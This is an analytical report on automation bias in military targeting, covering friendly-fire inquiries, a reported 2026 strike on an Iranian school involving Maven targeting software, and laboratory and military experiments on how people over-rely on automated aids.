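The inquiries into the *Vincennes* and Patriot incidents give enough detail for a rough classification. None of the four has a single cause.

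| Case | Safeguard in place | Bad data | Over-reliance or disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | IFF, radar height, radio warnings | A military code attached to the wrong aircraft | Crew disregarded correct height data and relied on one another's reports |
| Tornado, 2003 | IFF, limits on what counts as a missile, crew's decision to fire | No transponder reply; a definition that was too broad | Training to trust the system, one of eight contributory factors |
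| F-16, 2003 | Recognition by the battery and the pilot | A friendly radar that seemed hostile | Not established |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Launchers on standby | A missile track with no missile | Over-trust according to Hawley; broken procedures according to Central Command |

Bad data appears in every row, partly because investigators can find it more easily than a person's state of mind. A computer tape can show that an aircraft was climbing, but not why a sailor said it was descending. Witnesses are a poor substitute for tapes. Several of the *Vincennes* crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or at the moment of impact, and without the tapes their agreement would have looked like strong evidence. The Department of Defense found that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell.

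The choice of investigators also affects what they find. Military operators usually staff the boards, and *Machine Failing* argues that they tend to avoid the senior officials who bought the equipment. The 153-page *Vincennes* report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. In his comments, Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran, for starting the fight with the gunboats and letting an airliner take off into it. Investigators from the side that fired have a reason to look for causes elsewhere, so their admissions of fault are more credible than their attempts to excuse it.

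Hindsight is harder to remove, because a board always knows which warning turned out to matter, but evidence from before an accident helps. Three weeks after the *Vincennes* fired, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a review of Aegis testing. It had finished the interviews for the review in March, before the disaster, so the disaster did not influence its criticisms. Tests at sea had been so predictable that crews could work out roughly where and when a threat would appear, which left them with little practice at handling an ambiguous one.

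Secrecy leaves other gaps. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and outsiders know the harshest remarks of the Army's board mainly because Hawley quoted them. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death, and then published only a summary. Readers can't check whether the unpublished pages support the charge of broken procedures or Hawley's defence of the crews.

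The most serious gap is that nobody counted the times a safeguard worked. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, but that figure leaves out every false track on which a crew held its fire. The accident reports would read much the same whether crews were sceptical and rarely failed, rejecting 200 such tracks and accepting two, or trusted the computer completely, accepting the only two they saw.

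## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon released a summary of the Patriot findings, but it has published nothing from its investigation of this strike. American records still listed the building as part of the naval base next door, although it had been a school for about ten years. The main public accounts agree on that error but differ on whether staff failed to notice it because they were relying on Maven, their targeting software.

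### The site and the strike

The school stood beside a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to the encyclopedia article *2026 Minab school attack*, satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the complex's wall. By September 2016, a new wall separated the two, and the school had three entrances of its own, none with a military checkpoint. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of American press reports, describes commercial images from 2018 that show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

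According to Amnesty International, the air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 that morning, and the provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later. Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. It says three missiles hit the compound, while Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that two hit the school.

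Reported death tolls also differ. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) gave 168, roughly the Iranian government's figure. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180 in May. In a letter of 13 July, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children, and wrote that this would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Later figures are lower. Torpey gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and a United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

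The website Iran Today reports a much lower count than any of these and accuses the Iranian government of inflating the toll. It says that Hengaw, a human rights group, had confirmed only 58 victims by name after three weeks of work. But the government had shut down the internet on the day of the attack, which kept Amnesty from speaking directly to witnesses and families. Hengaw would have faced the same obstacle, so its 58 names are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the full toll. The UN figure is more recent and comes from a body that took no part in the war. If that figure and the count of 123 children are both right, nearly four in five of the dead were children.

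### What the Pentagon has confirmed

The Pentagon has officially confirmed very little. In March it opened a formal investigation and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that directed the strike. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held on to it since, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end".

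An unnamed official told CNN, in a story KEYT also carried, that the delay was because Central Command needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon had meanwhile put off a standard intelligence review of the strike. The official said the investigation was meant to replace that review. Another CNN source said the review could have supplied evidence, though it would not have determined who was at fault.

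In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would be withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). No release has been reported since.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility either. Unnamed officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary inquiry had found American forces responsible, and the newspaper's own study of satellite images and videos also suggested that they were. The UN mission also attributed the strike to the United States and saw grounds to believe it was a war crime. The public has only unnamed officials' statements to journalists about the causes, and can't check them against the report.

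### How the old label survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school as a target and passed that information to Central Command, according to New York Times reporting that Gizmodo summarised in March. Investigators did not yet understand how the incorrect information had been passed on. They were also looking at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite images for the armed forces.

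Most of what has emerged since comes from a Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September, which cites officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. According to 凤凰网's summary, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the old label stayed in the database.

The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the Modernized Integrated Database, from which staff draw no-strike lists, and a newer system called MARS, and that the move to MARS is late. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, an agency spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts. That hardly answers the criticism, because in this case an analyst had done the work but the agency had no reliable way to turn the finding into a corrected record.

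Staff also reportedly bypassed warnings that old intelligence should be verified again before use. Anyone who overrode such a warning would have known that the record might be out of date. But the people who prepared the target list were not necessarily the people who approved the strike, so some of those involved may have seen no warning and assumed the record was sound.

### Was the school on the no-strike list?

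Whether the school was on the no-strike list is still not public. The available evidence suggests it wasn't, or at least that nobody who handled the target saw an entry. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a 24 July letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the school was on preselected lists of verified targets. American doctrine keeps protected places and targets on separate lists, so one building should not be on both. The former officials and other sources who spoke to Albergotti said staff would have removed the building from the target list if they had known it was a school.

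The school could have been missing from the no-strike list without anyone deciding to leave it off. Under the 2015 rules, the initial search for a no-strike list would have missed a building coded as military. The analyst's note might have prompted someone to change the code or nominate the school for the list, but it was in another system. This explanation is inferred from rules that are no longer in force.

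It is also possible that the database held two conflicting records for the site, one as a school and one as a military building. In that case the school could have been on the no-strike list already, and carefully comparing the two lists on a map would have revealed the conflict. The difference matters for judging the staff. If the no-strike list had no entry for the school, even a diligent search would have reassured them, but if it had one, somebody skipped or misread a check that would have saved the children.

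A wrong label would have weakened the other safeguards too. If staff thought the building was purely military, they would have left the pupils out of the damage estimate. Vetting and validation could also have started from the same database record. Three independent checks that each missed a wrong label one time in five would all miss it only once in 125 cases. But if all three relied only on the same wrong record, they would miss the error every time, and so would a fourth check of the same kind.

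### Maven's role in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which began in the 2010s as a tool to help analysts search huge amounts of video. According to Defense One (2026), Google designed the tool but withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and the data company Palantir took over the work. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven now combines data from many sources and that senior officials confirmed the Pentagon relied on it for targeting in Iran.

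Anthropic's language model Claude is one part of this system. The New York Times reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not create targets directly. Early speculation that a chatbot had picked the school was therefore wrong about how Central Command used Claude.

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That was ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. That is an average of about 430 a day, less than half the first day's pace.

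Many people worked in parallel and some targets had been on lists for years, so the average of one target every 86 seconds (a thousand in 24 hours) was not the time available to review each one. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter summarising Bloomberg's findings, gives a better indication. It reports that the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and that Maven helped staff cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes.

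Forces that strike more targets a day can kill more civilians even if people check each target as carefully as before. Suppose one target in 1,000 is a school mislabeled as a military site, and the usual checks miss the error. At 100 strikes a day, forces would hit such a school about once every ten days, and at 1,000 a day, about once a day. The increase would come entirely from the number of strikes, so it would not show that staff had become complacent.

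Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. On this view, the main fault lies with the commanders who set the pace. An individual officer who approved targets too quickly may have had no realistic way to slow down.

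### The dispute over reliance on Maven

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it was probably a common human mistake in war. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. In September, officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI among a series of preventable failures, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. The headline of Erfan's newsletter, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than what those officials said.

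Both sets of officials may be right. The March accounts mainly concern where the error came from, while the September account also concerns why nobody caught it. The label dated from years before the war, when the building was part of the base. Staff could still have failed to check it in 2026 because they thought software would do so.

Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind potential targets. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, these people were relying on a safeguard that Maven did not have. Erfan reports that Palantir later added a function for finding such inconsistencies, which also suggests that the earlier version could not find them or did so poorly.

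An example with invented numbers shows how misleading that belief could be. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date, and that staff think Maven flags nine out of ten such records. If they see no flags, they conclude that probably no more than one or two outdated records remain. But if Maven never checks whether records are outdated, all ten remain, and the lack of flags is no evidence that any record is current. Unlike a detector that misses many errors but catches some, a check that doesn't exist can only make staff less careful.

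This would be an omission error. But even if some staff had this expectation, it may not have caused this strike. To prove that it did, investigators would need to show that the people who handled the Minab target shared the expectation, and that they would otherwise have looked at a recent image or searched for other records. Those people might have skipped these steps anyway because they lacked time or trusted the Defense Intelligence Agency.

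EconoTimes writes that, according to Bloomberg, Maven also recommended the school site as a target. If so, staff may also have made a commission error by following wrong advice. In Albergotti's account, people had selected the target from an old list. The two accounts could both be true if staff loaded existing targets into Maven and the software then ranked them. The recommendation would then have contained no new evidence about the building, but staff could still have mistaken it for fresh confirmation, because a ten-year-old label looks more current on a modern screen with a priority beside it.

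David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this isn't evidence against over-reliance, which can only occur when a person makes the decision. Palantir's reply doesn't rule out over-reliance either. Even if the company bears no responsibility for the data, its customers may have trusted its product to do something it couldn't.

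All of these witnesses have an interest in where the blame falls. Palantir sells the software, and officials whose own organisations made mistakes may want to share the blame with a contractor. The September officials' account deserves more weight than that of the officials who spoke in March, before the independent investigator had submitted a report, because the September officials were probably better informed. Over-reliance is a credible contributing cause, but outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed until the Pentagon publishes the report.

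A later test suggests that a language model might not have noticed the error. In simulated trials run by the evaluation company Vals, Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69 to 72 per cent of the time, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). That model is newer than any that Central Command could have used in February. The test can't show what Maven did before the strike, but it gives staff little reason to assume that a more capable model would have provided the check they expected.

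Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more broadly that civilian harm can come to seem normal when armed forces use such software habitually. The Minab strike is consistent with this argument but cannot test it, because a test would require comparing how staff reacted to civilian deaths before and after they adopted the software, or in units that used it and units that didn't.

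### What would have stopped the strike

A corrected record would have been the surest protection. If the analyst's note had reached the main database in 2019, staff could have coded the building as a school, and the search for protected places would have found it seven years later without anyone being unusually alert. The base next door would still have been a target, so a missile that missed, or a large enough explosion, could have endangered the pupils. But the damage estimate would have had to include the school.

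The introduction to Boothby's article raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a military complex. More distance would have reduced the danger from attacks on the base, but it would not have removed the danger from the wrong label, because that label was attached to the school building itself.

A human reviewer could have stopped the strike by looking at a recent image and asking whether the building was still military, not just whether it stood at the listed coordinates. The football pitch and painted walls were visible from above by 2018, although a building's new use often is not.

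Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, argues in MyJoyOnline that an emphasis on speed leaves very little time to verify targets, and that people who hand their critical thinking to software come to depend on it. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to examine the site. The school had been behind its own wall for more than nine years, and the analyst's correction was about seven years old, so a lack of time in late February explains only why the last check failed. That check still mattered a great deal because all the earlier ones had failed.

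Less trust in Maven would not have corrected the label by itself. Staff would also have needed the time and people to act on their doubts, and by then Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Unlike the Patriot crews, though, they had a good second source, because commercial images of the school were available to anyone.

Maven might have caught the error if it had actually flagged old intelligence and could read the analyst's note or compare the label with new images. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check would have worked only if the public map showed the school and staff had not dismissed the warning along with many false ones.

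Maven's speed may have contributed to the deaths even if nobody trusted the software too much. Without Maven, the wrong label would still have existed and the school might still have been on the target list, but forces would have struck fewer places on the first morning. If they could have hit only 100 of 1,000 targets that day, chosen at random, the school would have had a one in ten chance of being attacked. A later strike would still have destroyed the building, but after a day of war the classrooms might well have been empty.

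A strike at night would probably have killed far fewer children and teachers, even with the wrong label in the database. But staff who believed the building belonged to a naval base had no reason to plan around a school day. Sophia Jones of Human Rights Watch (2026) said an investigation should establish whether those responsible should have known that the building was a school and would be full of children and teachers before midday.

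## Laboratory experiments on automation complacency

To test whether automation makes people less careful, psychologists give one group a machine that usually works, give another group the same job without it, and count what each group misses when the machine fails. People with the machine tend to miss more, especially when they have other work to do or when checking is laborious. Nobody can run the same comparison on the last days of February 2026 to see whether staff without Maven would have looked at a newer photograph of the school. The experiments are the best evidence that a safeguard can make people check less, but many of the participants were students, and no one's life depended on their answers.

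### Why people stop checking

The drone operator with four video feeds and one civilian detector can illustrate the attention model in Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

Complacency starts with competing tasks. The operator can't watch four feeds, answer the radio and follow the aircraft's position all at once. The feed with the detector is the obvious one to neglect, because software is already scanning it.

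The operator then comes to trust the detector after repeatedly checking the feed and finding that it was right. The checks start to seem like a waste of time, so the operator looks less often and for shorter periods. Operators may do this without consciously deciding to, and one who now glances at the feed once every few minutes may sincerely report monitoring it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) concluded in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that people can follow a machine's wrong advice for three reasons. Some don't check all the relevant information. Some check it, see that it contradicts the machine, and believe the machine anyway. Others look at the contradictory information but don't take it in. A computer record of an officer opening a satellite image is therefore weak evidence that the officer checked the target.

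How operators later rely on a machine depends on whether they discover its errors. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct results does. But crews rarely discover a detector's misses, so those misses may never reduce their trust in it.

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is too little to do. Giving a crew less work would help if competing tasks are the problem, but could make things worse if idleness is. Both explanations could apply to Patriot crews, who have long idle watches and sudden emergencies.

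### The founding experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The computer missed some faults, which the participants had to catch.

For some participants, the computer consistently corrected either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults. For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants caught 82 per cent of the faults the computer missed when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. The computer's average reliability was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference, and participants apparently found a computer with constant reliability easier to ignore.

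When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. They could clearly see the faults, so when they had three tasks to do, they were probably looking elsewhere.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave two groups gauges that were always right, and gave one of the groups a computer that also announced problems and recommended actions. On six events where the computer failed to announce a problem, people without it responded correctly 97 per cent of the time, and people with it 59 per cent. *Automation*, a report on what appears to be the same experiment, gives 65 per cent for the group with the computer. Some participants also made commission errors, following the computer's recommendations when the gauges contradicted them.

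The aid improved performance overall. According to the report, people without it were right about 84 per cent of the time and people with it about 89 per cent, almost exactly the aid's own reliability. But participants with the aid failed on problems that people without it almost always handled correctly. An army that measured only average accuracy would miss these failures and conclude that the aid was worth having, even if the failures involved hospitals missing from a list.

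### How much people check, and when

Later experiments recorded whether people checked the automation's advice. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. To verify most diagnoses, students had to open between two and four readings, which let the researchers see what each student had checked. Each reading stayed visible for 10 seconds. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

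The aid improved performance and reduced the workload, but it also led to complacency and automation bias. Manzey and colleagues found these effects whether the aid only named the fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair once the student agreed. They had expected the effects to be stronger when the aid did more of the work.

In two earlier studies with similar simulations, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not checked all the readings they needed, and few participants who had checked them all made the mistake. The gap between the two rates is a good reason not to apply any single laboratory error rate to a targeting cell.

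Other research suggests that the machine's share of the task does matter. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used an automated aid to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. When the aid was wrong, many pilots followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Their performance suffered more if the aid recommended an action than if it only reported where the ice was.

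Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, tested 46 students and 44 older adults on a simulated targeting task. They had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a grid while watching for a radio call sign. An aid that was right 80 per cent of the time listed either all nine possible pairs or only the best three. Both age groups were more complacent with the shorter list. A ranked shortlist saves effort partly by removing comparisons that might have revealed a mistake.

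Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies to see whether automation bias depends on having competing tasks. They found it even when people had only one task, typically when that task involved diagnosis and the machine's answer was complicated to check. This fits the evidence on targeting better than the 1993 experiment does, because checking a target can be harder than glancing at a gauge. Finding out whether a building is still a barracks may mean comparing photographs from several years and searching more than one database, and an officer may skip that work even with nothing else to do. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few of the studies reported whether errors were significantly more common with the machine than without it, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of studies suggests.

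### Aids for telling friend from foe

The experiments that come closest to testing a military safeguard involve devices meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. One design works like the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on aircraft. A laser on the rifle signals the target, and the transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A target that doesn't reply is "unknown" and may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder.

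Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) used a simpler aid in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. With help from an automated detector, students judged whether pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they trusted the detector. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made them trust and use the detector more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Explaining a weakness to a crew may therefore reassure them when they should be careful, perhaps because people who know why a machine fails assume they also know how often it fails.

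#### Telling users how reliable the device is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people interpret the "unknown" response. Bryant (2009) describes the method in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of the Canadian defence research project behind their work. The method uses signal detection theory to measure separately how well people can tell friends from enemies and how readily they shoot.

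The device's reliability should change that readiness. Suppose, for example, that a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies. If one in five transponders fails, the device identifies 40 friends and reports 60 unknown figures, 10 of them friends. If half the transponders fail, it reports 75 unknown figures, 25 of them friends. The odds that an unknown figure is an enemy are 5 to 1 in the first case and 2 to 1 in the second. A soldier who considers shooting a friend and sparing an enemy equally bad should therefore demand visual evidence two and a half times as strong before shooting in the second case.

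Wang and colleagues calculated the ideal readiness to shoot for each condition and compared it with participants' actual readiness. A participant who was too ready to shoot at unknown figures was relying on the device too much. Bryant reports that participants had trouble estimating the device's reliability, but trusted and relied on it appropriately once the researchers told them how reliable it was. In a follow-up experiment, people relied on the device more appropriately when a single display element showed both the identification and its reliability than when separate elements did.

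Telling people about a fault did not help in another Canadian study. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had 24 participants play an infantry soldier in a computer simulation with a rifle-mounted device, a hand-held display of friendly soldiers' positions, or no aid. Both aids significantly reduced shootings of friendly soldiers.

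In a second experiment, also with 24 participants, the display was 10 seconds behind. Participants still hit about as many enemies, but they shot significantly more friends, whether or not the researchers had warned them about the delay. They also tended strongly to shoot, although it would have been sensible to hold fire more often with an outdated display.

The results probably differ because people could act on one kind of information but not the other. Someone who knows that one unknown figure in three is a friend can wait for better evidence, but someone told that a display is 10 seconds old still doesn't know where anyone is now. Staff with an outdated no-strike list are closer to the second situation, because they can't tell from a general warning which entries are old.

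#### A possible side effect for civilians

In the first of these experiments, participants with the hand-held display tended towards shooting, although the display was up to date. With the rifle device, or with no aid, they tended to hold fire. Bryant and Smith measured shootings of friends, not civilians, so they could not tell whether the tendency towards shooting would have led to civilian deaths. But civilians carry no transponders, and if soldiers learn that a figure missing from the display is usually an enemy, a device that protects their comrades could put bystanders in more danger.

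Most of this research used screens, but *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a live-fire test in which twelve American military police wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles had an identification aid that was either always right or right 60 per cent of the time. Both visibility and the aid's reliability significantly affected performance. The test was more realistic than a computer game, but twelve soldiers are too few to give a dependable estimate of how much people rely on such an aid.

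### What experience, training and accountability changed

Experts also show complacency and bias, so experience on the job offers little protection. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

Training does seem to help when it shows people that the aid can fail. Manzey and colleagues report that participants were more likely to check a diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail, for example during training. Seeing a failure gives people a reason to check. Patriot crews before 2003 apparently practiced mostly with the system working correctly, which teaches people to trust it.

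Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces over-reliance on automation. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those students made fewer errors. A similar experiment with airline pilots, reported by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in *Automation bias* (1998), found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. A military regulation can make officers answerable for a strike, but it is much less certain that it can make them feel accountable, as these pilots did.

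Some of the pilots also remembered seeing readings that confirmed the computer's message, although there had been no such readings. An officer who sincerely testifies to having checked a target could be making the same mistake.

Researchers have also tried showing people the machine's reasoning. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had participants guide a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated landscape while software suggested route changes. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the software's reasons made them less complacent, but adding details that created ambiguity made them more complacent again. When they also had information about the suggested route, seeing the reasons made little difference. Explanations may therefore be most useful to people who have little other information, though these people are also the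 least able to tell whether an explanation is true.

### When checking less is rational

In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue that researchers have been too quick to call people complacent. Attention is limited, and a sensible person directs it where it is most likely to matter. If a machine rarely fails, even an ideal observer would check it only occasionally and would miss some of its failures. To prove complacency, researchers therefore have to work out how often people should have checked the machine and show that they checked it less often.

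A simple rule makes the argument precise. A check is worth making if

p × q × H > C

where p is the probability that the machine is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error, H is the harm this would prevent, and C is the cost of the check, including whatever the person leaves unwatched in the meantime.

If civilians are present in one of every 200 cases in which a detector gives no warning, and a crew that looks for itself finds them four times out of five, the chance that a check will make a difference is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, or one in 250. Checking is then worthwhile only if missing the civilians is more than 250 times as bad as spending time on the check. A student in an experiment who loses one point for missing a fault and one point for neglecting the fuel gauge would do better to stop checking. A drone crew is weighing twenty seconds of work against several lives,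 so it should check unless those twenty seconds would put other people in comparable danger.

The objection applies strongly to the 1993 experiment. Participants caught only a third of the computer's misses, but that figure doesn't show how often they looked, or whether looking more often would have harmed their steering. Skitka and colleagues' results could also reflect a reasonable tradeoff, since people with the aid did better overall and worse only when it failed. The objection is weaker against the studies that recorded which readings people opened, because someone who skips a necessary reading can't know whether the diagnosis is right. Even then, skipping it might be sensible if the aid is nearly always correct and time is short.

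The argument is less convincing as a defence of military operators because it assumes that people know roughly how reliable the machine is. The participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not know this until someone told them, and operators in war may have even worse information.

More importantly, the operator has to do the checking, but civilians bear the harm if nobody does. Checking takes time and effort, and the operator may be reprimanded for letting a target escape. It can therefore be rational for the operator to rely on the system much more than is justified once civilian lives count in full, as they do under the law of war. If this happens in a targeting cell, telling staff to be more vigilant will achieve little while commanders continue to reward speed.

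### How far the results apply to war

The low stakes probably make people look more careless than they would be in combat, because a student who misses a simulated fault gets the same course credit, while an officer who approves a strike may expect to live with the consequences. But danger can also make judgement worse. In another experiment Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. When the instructions warned of a general threat, they identified slightly more friendly or neutral figures as hostile, though the effect was only marginally significant. Fear can thus lead to the same error as trust in a machine, and an experiment without fear can't show how the two combine.

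Short sessions and frequent failures probably make these experiments understate complacency. The more reliable computer in the 1993 experiment missed one fault in eight, and Leidheiser's aid was wrong on one trial in five, so participants had plenty of warning that the machine could fail. If a target database were wrong about one building in 1,000, a team reviewing ten targets a day would meet an error about once every 100 days, and might not recognise it. People who stop checking a machine that fails several times an hour are unlikely to be more watchful with one that seems to work for months.

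Newer work has not closed this gap. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments with 208 and 163 participants, far more than most of the studies of combat identification. However, the experiments concern weather forecasts, and people soon find out when a forecast is wrong.

Laboratory tasks also usually let participants find the right answer. The gauges in Skitka and colleagues' simulator were always correct, so a participant who looked at them could have caught every error. A drone operator may check the video carefully and still be unable to see who is inside a building. Careful checking would therefore not have prevented some wartime errors that look like complacency, and an experiment with perfect gauges can't show how many.

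## Experiments on soldiers and targeting software

Several experiments resemble war more closely than the laboratory work on gauges does, because they tested military personnel or gave civilians military tasks. Their results seem to conflict. Israeli soldiers were reluctant to approve strikes that software had proposed, American cadets seldom followed an algorithm's wrong advice, and labels from mock software had no detectable effect on Australian cadets. In another experiment, however, people reversed their decisions about whether to kill because a robot disagreed. Differences in what each team measured explain much of the apparent conflict. None of these experiments tested what soldiers do when a safeguard gives no warning.

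### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed about 9,000 ordinary adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did the same timed aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets later did. They practised five times with feedback, then tried to identify ten aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, with some features hidden.

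Participants received advice after most answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They deferred most to a human when the adviser was described as well tested, but more to an algorithm when it was described as still in training. They changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with better-hidden aircraft, so the experiment can't separate the effects of haste and a poor view.

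Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to learn how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after an algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The fall is less certain than the rise because few participants were experts, with three-quarters scoring below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

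The bigger problem is that switching is not the same as over-reliance. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from an adviser described as extensively tested. If the advice was wrong about half the time, as random assignment implies, it contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. Participants switched in 23 per cent of rounds, so they would have given way in slightly fewer than half of all disagreements. Given what the researchers had told them, many arguably relied on the adviser too little.

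### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

A later experiment at West Point suggests that the public differs from the military staff who identify aircraft, although Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect this. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets the test from the earlier survey and compared them with 702 survey participants who had attended university and were no older than 25.

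The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The approximate row in this table is based on the assumption that the algorithm was wrong in half of those rounds.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
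| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As an approximate share of rounds with wrong advice | 8% | 18% |
| Same share after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues report two figures for how often the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm. The lower figure, 3.9 per cent, includes rounds in which the algorithm was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The higher figure, 8.3 per cent, covers only the rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusting it for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI barely changed it. The higher figure is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a cadet will accept an error, but it rests on few errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

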